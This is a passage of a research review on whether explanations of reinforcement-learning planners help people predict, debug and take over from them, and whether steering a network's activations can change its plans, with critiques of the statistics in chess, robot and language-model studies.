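Making a planner readable, or adding explanations to a finished one, is worthwhile only if people can use what they read, for example to predict the planner's next move, find a fault or take over in time. Few researchers check this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a study with users.

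### Ratings and tests

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask participants how much they like it, how well they understand the agent and how much they trust it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings are weak evidence because they measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it works for its purpose. Ratings may also change with the wording of a question or the mix of participants. An explanation that leaves people confident but wrong may be worse for them than no explanation.

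More trust also isn't always better. If the convoy planner has learned to drive north instead of to the depot, an explanation that makes the officer trust it more does harm.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend tests that have right and wrong answers. For the convoy planner, they might look like this:

| What people predict | Example | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which road will the convoy take at this junction? | It can be easy to guess, and it covers one step out of hundreds |
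| Subgoal | Which place is the convoy making for first? | Nobody has an objective way to establish an agent's true subgoal |
| Goal | Is the planner saving time, saving fuel or avoiding attack? | It requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to take the main road? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

Researchers can also measure how well a person and an agent do together, but a team may do well without any explanation. Every study should therefore include a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action, to show how much participants would have guessed anyway. Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for ratings, mainly to check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy.

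Studies still often use people's opinions as evidence. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explain agents in a strategy game with graphs of cause and effect. Their evidence that the graphs help people is feedback from an exploratory study with experts. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, asks participants how much they trust the system and which of two explanations they prefer.

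### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested how well 100 people could identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained each Ms. Pac-Man agent to pursue one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and made four guesses with each kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

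| Explanation | Right answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only with the video. The forecast worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that goal had negative rewards. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

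The sentence naming the next action is close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend, since it gives no reasons. Yet people rated their understanding almost as high with this sentence as with the video. They were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers they based on it, but only 28% of those 220 were right.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than the gap between confidence and accuracy. Towers had helped develop both the video and the forecast, each participant answered only four questions per method, and several said the task or the explanations confused them.

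### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh and colleagues included a group without explanations in their study of the coffee-making robot. All 70 participants watched the robot fail in four scenarios and saw four snapshots of each attempt. With each snapshot, 37 of the participants also saw an explanation, which was a generated image of the scene the robot expected. Participants then chose the cause of each failure from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it.

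As the researchers had hypothesized, the images helped people find the cause, made them more satisfied, raised their trust and reduced their mental effort. People with the images found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without them. Both groups took roughly three and a half minutes per scenario.

This is an odds ratio of 5.1. The odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, were 1.85 with the images and 0.36 without. People were right about 2.4 times as often with the images, not five times as often.

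The effect is large and appeared in all four scenarios, but the task suited the explanation. Every failure came from a change to the layout, so participants could find the cause by comparing the two images. If a planner fails because it learned a poor policy, the images may show no difference. Oddly, people with the images trusted the robot more, even though everyone had just watched it fail four times.

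*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that is better suited to faults in the policy itself. A user describes a situation, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, and the tool finds matching clips. In a debugging task, participants with some knowledge of AI did better with this tool than with a fixed summary of clips. They could guess what triggered the faulty behaviour and then search for clips that would disprove the guess. However, an expert has to choose the searchable conditions in advance, so a user can't search for a trigger that the expert left out.

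### Predicting the next move

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested people's predictions in a simulated rescue mission with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. If the engineer walks east, it may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, and its next move depends on which. The researchers copied each agent's behavior into a decision tree, and a language model turned the branch that led to a move into plain text.

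The 29 participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from this method, a human expert, a language model that had only examples of the agent's moves, or a template that listed the tests on the branch.

People predicted much better with the new method than without an explanation. The paper's appendix gives an odds ratio of 14.15 for this comparison, but the main text numbers the comparisons differently, which would make the ratio 4.01. The appendix names each comparison in words, so 14.15 is more likely to be right. If people were right 30% of the time without an explanation, a ratio of 14.15 would mean they were right 86% of the time with the new method, and a ratio of 4.01 would mean 63%.

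Everyone made their first prediction without an explanation, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. This can't be the whole reason, because people also had a second look with the other explanations and did worse with two of them.

The researchers found no significant difference between the new method's explanations and the expert's. This result rests on just 16 cases in which only one of the two led to a right prediction. The reported p-value of 0.455 implies that these cases split 10 to 6, so the study can't rule out a fairly large difference in either direction.

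Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They preferred the expert's explanations to the new method's. They liked explanations based only on examples of moves about as much as the new method's, although their predictions were far worse with the examples-only ones. In interviews, some participants said the examples-only explanations didn't match the agent's strategy, but they still liked them because they could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't tell which explanations contained false statements.

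### Judging whether an agent is safe

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested safety explanations on 270 people. The agents steered past obstacles to a goal while an attacker forced them into bad moves, and some agents had a safety policy that could take over. One third of the participants saw estimates of reward and risk for single situations, one third saw a graph that summarised the whole policy, and one third saw the graph with the estimates added. Within each third, groups of 30 saw agents with different safety methods.

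Participants answered three questions: what the agent would do in a risky state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The shares of right answers were:

| Explanation | Unprotected agents | Protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The combination tied with the plain graph for unprotected agents and led by 3.7 points for protected ones. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but this lead could easily be chance. Each percentage comes from 270 answers, which gives the difference a margin of error of about 7 points. A breakdown by safety method lists a much larger lead for one type of agent, 78.9% against 40.2%, but the 40.2% is probably a misprint for 67.8%. It doesn't fit the overall average, and no whole number of answers out of 90 gives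 40.2%.

The study also can't show whether any of the explanations helped, because every group received one. Every participant had watched an unprotected agent fail and a protected one succeed, so some could have answered from the videos alone. The graphs were also inaccurate, correctly predicting only about a third of the protected agents' actions.

Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. In eight of the nine groups, between 70% and 93% chose correctly. In the other group, which saw only the estimates, 40% did, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

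### Taking over at the right moment

A supervisor can take over too rarely or too often. Menkes and colleagues treat each takeover as a decision that carries a fixed penalty and lasts a set number of steps. Suppose the penalty is 2 points and the driver would score 10 points, before the penalty, over the next stretch of road. Taking over gains 1 point if the car would score 7 on its own, but loses 1 point if it would score 9. The driver therefore has to know how well both they and the car would perform.

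In the study, a simulated car drove badly in the leftmost lane of a highway, where it only accelerated or only braked, but well in the other three. Each of the 160 participants watched a five-episode summary that scored either high or low on the researchers' measure of how well a summary conveys the car's policy. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over from the car. People who had seen the high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02).

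This shows that the choice of clips matters, but not that a summary is better than none, because every participant saw a summary. The task also left out much of what makes takeovers hard. Participants didn't have to notice a problem in moving traffic, because the scenes were already paused at the critical moment, and they didn't have to drive afterwards. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues also found that people gave collisions too much weight. If a summary contained a crash, people tended to match it with an agent that crashed, even if that agent drove at a different speed and changed lanes differently from the one in the summary.

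People can step in at a sensible moment and still make a poor correction. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. An explanation that improves only the timing of corrections wouldn't help people choose better actions.

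The robot can also choose when to request an intervention. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learns to do this while exploring an area. After an intervention, it covered 7.7 square metres more than when it carried on alone in closely matched situations. This could free the supervisor from watching constantly, but it probably wouldn't help with a planner that has learned the wrong goal, because such a planner can make steady progress towards that goal.

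### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess much better than any person, so people may lack the concepts to understand its plans. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts inside its network and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

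AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. For each concept, the researchers looked for a vector $v$ that separates the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the same for an inferior line, and $T$ is the length of the line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps most of them at zero. One can reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something.

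To find which of these vectors represented teachable concepts, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate each concept. They kept the concept only if this version then did better on new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could represent them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

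The grandmasters first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
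| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. Several moves later, this weakness made a queen sacrifice possible. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

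Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given how the gains and losses are distributed, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. As a control, the weaker version of AlphaZero was also trained on randomly chosen positions, from which it learned much less, but the grandmasters had no such control. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have shown whether this was the explanation. Even so, this is the only one of these studies in which experts learned to predict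 a planner that plays better than they do.

### Trust in wrong advice

An explanation can also make people accept a bad decision. The clearest figures come from research on AI advice in general, not on planners. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the AI's suggestion differed from their choice, people switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong. At these rates, the advice makes people less accurate overall if the AI is right in fewer than about 41% of the disagreements.

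*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. In a neuroradiology study, detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper suggests making users actively look for errors, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, so that they don't dismiss good advice.

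As more explanations of planners become fluent text, they may give users a false sense of understanding. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that fluent text can have this effect and reports that users strongly prefer written summaries of a policy to clips of the agent. Because of this concern, *From Actions to Words* (2025), an earlier study that Admoni co-wrote, collected ratings but also had participants match each summary to one of three agents after watching short videos of them.

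### A trial with a working planner

Apart from the chess study, most of these tests used small worlds and short sessions. The coffee robot moved on a 15-by-15 grid, and participants typically needed 21 minutes for that study and 14 for the one on Ms. Pac-Man. An officer who supervises a convoy planner for months would see hundreds of plans. The officer might learn how it tends to plan without explanations, and might also stop reading the explanations. Short studies can't show whether the benefits would grow or disappear over that time.

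Small studies can also miss modest benefits. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants rated a new kind of summary slightly higher for completeness than an older one, but the other ratings did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the summaries are equally good.

A better trial would follow officers over several weeks as they approve or change plans in a realistic simulator. The researchers would assign them at random to three groups:

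- The first sees only the plan.
- The second also sees a real explanation of it.
- The third sees an equally fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how the planner chose.

If the third group did as well as the second, the content of the explanations would not be what helped.

The researchers would plant faults in some of the plans, such as driving north instead of to the depot. The simulator would run each original plan and the officer's version of it to show whether the officer's change helped. The researchers would have to count both the bad plans that officers caught and the good plans that they rejected. If explanations raised the share of bad plans caught from 60% to 80%, but also raised the share of good plans rejected from 20% to 40%, they would mainly have made the officers more suspicious.

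The trial would have to be much larger than most of these studies. Each group would need about 350 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70%. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. The explanations would count as useful if the second group's convoys did better than those of both other groups, including on maps the officers hadn't seen before.

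## Do edits to a network's internals work beyond small games?

An officer who finds a fault in a plan still needs a way to change it. Editing the network's internals could change the whole plan rather than a single step. The best evidence for such edits comes from the Sokoban and maze networks, whose activations form a map of the board.

Researchers disagree about whether editing a network's internals works for robot arms or language models. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that their robot experiments give a "resounding affirmative answer". Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on language models in *RealControlBench* and found it unreliable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people still can't reliably control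 what neural networks do.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is much more complex than Sokoban, and its strongest neural network engine, Leela Chess Zero, wasn't built for research. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the part of Leela that proposes moves, without the search program that normally runs alongside it. This part is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

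In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations of one square into a run on the original board, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move:

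$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

They did this for 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square of the player's second move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, copying the activations for the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

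The researchers also found a component, called an attention head, that often passes information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that each control a link like this. Setting the one for this link to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

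This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its next one. But the puzzles were ones that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. And the edits only disrupted a good plan. Nobody made the network adopt a different plan and follow it for several moves, as researchers did in Sokoban.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead up to the player's fourth move. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favor either of two first moves. Disturbing the follow-up to one move often made the other more likely, which suggests that the network compares two lines of play. However, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters mainly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In some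 other types of puzzle, no single head had much effect, so an operator would need different edits for different positions.

### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

Even an accurate reading of the network's plan may not predict its next move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) computed the move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers replaced bold moves, such as sacrifices, with safer ones.

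The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats by adding a vector to its activations in layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The result supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. But the vector must do more than recover answers that some layer had already found, because adding it also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so the same edit could make the network play ordinary games worse.

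Leela still has a separate list of activations for each square, so these studies show that researchers can find plans in a much more complex game, but not that they can do so in a network without this kind of layout. Some planners could be given one. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that an architecture matching the structure of the board raised Leela's strength by more than 100 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale in chess, and made the network easier to analyse square by square. A convoy planner that works on a road map could perhaps have a similar layout without performing worse.

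### Steering robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so experiments that edit them are better evidence about the editing method than about reinforcement learning planners.

Häon and colleagues looked for neurons in such a model whose output pointed towards words like "fast" or "slow". They picked groups of 10 or 20 and fixed their activations at a chosen value while a simulated robot arm carried out ten long tasks. Fixing the "fast" neurons made the gripper move 28% further on average than fixing the "slow" ones. The model has 7 billion parameters and no map of the room, so useful edits are possible in large networks. But these edits change how the arm moves, not the order of its steps, and the distance the gripper travels doesn't show whether the robot still completes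 its task.

World action models are closer to planners because they predict future states of the scene along with the robot's actions. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad et al., 2026) tested three of these models on simulated household tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket. It made the tasks harder by moving the camera, changing the gripper's starting position or adding noise to the images.

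For each disturbance, the steering vector is the average difference between activations recorded with and without it. The simplest method adds this vector at a fixed strength, whether or not the activations need correcting. The paper's own method, WA-LQR, corrects the activations in proportion to their distance from a target. If the target is 5 and the current value is 4.5, a fixed addition of 2 would overshoot to 6.5, while a correction based on the gap would add at most about 0.5.

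The average success rates were:

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera moved | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
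| LingBot-VA | Gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Steering helped Cosmos-Policy most, especially with noisy images. In LingBot-VA, the gains of 3 points could easily be due to chance, and the fixed vector lowered success with noisy images by 21 points. Hong and colleagues had predicted that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer, because its activations with and without a disturbance were hard to separate. An operator could check how well these activations separate before relying on an edit. But Hong and colleagues know of no way to predict which tasks will share a steering vector. They tested groups of tasks that had looked similar inside Cosmos-Policy.

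Changing the prompt instead, by splitting the instruction into smaller tasks, reduced Cosmos-Policy's success with noisy images from 26.7% to 0.7%. Internal steering can therefore fix problems that prompting can't. However, it improved how the robot carried out its existing task and didn't give it a different plan.

### Steering language-model agents

Agents based on language models can plan long tasks, such as finding an object in a simulated house, heating it and putting it away. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steered three language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They used the models as they were, without reinforcement learning on these tasks.

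The system stores activations from the agent's earlier successes and failures. For each new task, it finds similar past tasks, extracts the main direction in which the successful attempts differ from the failed ones, and adds that direction to the activations for every word the agent writes.

In one heating task, the agent took 33 steps without steering and 14 with it. Features the researchers associate with early planning and placing objects became more active. Part of this increase may come directly from adding the steering vector, which can contain those same features. The shorter run is better evidence that the edit affected behaviour, but it is a single example.

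Across a set of household tasks, steering with a vector chosen for each task raised the success rate of the largest model, Qwen3-8B, from 39.6% to 56.7%. A single fixed vector, computed from all the old tasks with a method called CAA, raised it to 47.0%. In an online shopping task, the fixed CAA vector reduced the model's average score from 46.3 to 20.7, while the vectors chosen for each task raised it slightly, to 48.2. Choosing a vector for each task avoids some of the damage, but the vector stays the same from the first step to the last, so an operator can't use it to give an instruction that changes partway through, such as "take the ford, then return to the main road".

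*RealControlBench* tests more precise control. Cai and colleagues compared several steering methods with written instructions on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to follow a rule about their answers, such as using only lowercase letters or ending with a fixed sentence. With the rule in the prompt, they followed it 90% to 96% of the time. When the researchers left the rule out and steered the activations instead, the models followed it 28% to 39% of the time with the best method for each. No steering method produced the fixed final sentence.

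In another test, an agent had to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool was available. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method produced the right first decision 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But when the missing information or tool then became available, only 16.3% of steered attempts succeeded, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

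In 600 longer conversations, the best steering method for the same model succeeded in 63, and prompting succeeded in 57. The lead is small, and the researchers chose that method from five after seeing the results. All three models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and stronger models may respond differently.

The side effects could be severe. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAA shortened the model's written reasoning on maths problems by 19%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Prompting the model to reason more briefly shortened its reasoning by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

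*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports edits to a language model that did learn a task through reinforcement learning, made while it played a board game. For 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, the researchers copied activations from one board to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. After copying in layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same edit in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. An edit so close to the output resembles overriding the next action, and it doesn't show that the researchers found a plan they could change.

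### Plans written in words

Language-model agents can also write out their plans. An officer could steer such an agent without searching its activations, but only if its actions depend on the written plan. The officer would read the plan, replace "take the ford" with "take the main road" and let the agent continue.

When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a written procedure based on earlier tasks, its success rate in the household tasks rose from 39.6% to 62.7%. They also describe agents that skip steps in the middle of such a procedure. Combining the text with steering raised success to 66.4%. In the shopping task, however, adding steering to the text lowered another model's score from 55.0 to 51.2.

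In *RealControlBench*, Cai and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly about maths problems. It wrote 41.5% less, and its accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 77.0%, so much of the original text was apparently unnecessary for reaching the answer. Readers therefore can't assume that every written step contributed to the answer, although the shorter version may have kept the steps that did.

Neither experiment directly measures the faithfulness of an agent's own plan, because Zhao and colleagues supplied the procedures themselves and the maths problems involved no actions. A direct test would change one step in a plan the agent has just written, leave everything else alone, and check whether the agent carries out the new step. If the step is changed to "main road" and the agent still takes the ford, the text did not determine its route.

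Some systems don't reason in words. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies one of them, a chess model with a hidden scratchpad made of activations. A tool for reading activations found no meaningful content in the scratchpad, even though the researchers had first checked the tool on known content. They used six types of intervention because earlier work showed that the choice of edit can change the conclusion, even with the same model and data. One successful or failed edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores its plan.

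### Why edits fail

One common problem is that a network stores the same information in several places. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a position in which Leela could give checkmate with its queen, supported by a bishop. Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. The researchers found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that encode the bishop's cover of the queen's square. Cutting the link to the bishop in all three reduced the probability only to 23.4%, which suggests that other parts of the network carry the same information. Subtracting twice each feature's normal contribution reduced the probability to 0.7%. That edit does more than remove the information, so it may work partly by pushing the activations outside their normal range.

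Another problem is that adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, while some concepts lie on a curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives the example of the days of the week, which form a rough circle in the activations of a language model. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, the point halfway along a straight line from Monday to Friday would be

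$$\cos\left(\tfrac{3}{7} \times 180^\circ\right) \approx 0.22$$

from the centre, far from every day. When researchers steered the model along such a line, it started to predict words that weren't days at all. Steering along the curve moved its answer from one day to the next.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for a world model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Steering along a straight line made the car jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill. After such a jump, a planner might plan its next steps from a position it can't reach. The method requires enough examples to trace the curve, and these may be hard to collect for an abstract concept such as "avoid exposed roads".

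An operator also has to know which concept to look for. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that the plan would look like arrows on a board. No guess is as obvious for a robot or a language model. Even a concept that a probe can read easily may be the wrong place to intervene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that probes on vision-language-action models could read with over 99% accuracy how the models link an instruction to the scene, but the problem arose later, where the models produce actions.

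Lin and colleagues avoid some of the guessing by having a program split the activations into many features before anyone names them. In the checkmate position, switching off a feature that detects Leela's own pawn on the other side of the board raised the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 90.6%, and removing the pawn itself had almost the same effect. However, people still have to work out what each feature means, and the researchers found that language models are not yet reliable at this.

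### A test on a large planner

None of these studies tests whether a large planner adjusts the rest of its plan when given a new route. A decisive experiment would use a planner that learned from rewards and has no map of its surroundings in its activations, such as a household robot or an agent that uses a computer. The researchers would choose tasks with two workable routes and, without changing the instruction or the images, edit a step that the planner won't reach for some time, such as which door the robot uses after picking up a cup.

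Researchers would have to choose the concept, layer and strength of the edit before testing it on new tasks. They would also need to compare the edit with random vectors of the same length and with a written request for the other route, and measure how much it harms performance on unrelated tasks.

Suppose the planner normally takes the other route in 10% of tasks. The optimists would be right about that planner if the edit raised this to 80%, random vectors left it near 10%, and success on all tasks stayed about the same. The planner would also have to change the steps that nobody edited, for example by approaching the new door from the correct side. The sceptics would have the better case if the researchers could read the planned route but couldn't change it without making the planner fail the task.

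The researchers could test whether the edits depend on the layout by training two planners to perform equally well on the same task, one whose memory is shaped like the map and one whose memory isn't. If edits worked only in the first, designers who want to edit a planner's route would have to build the map's layout into the network before training.
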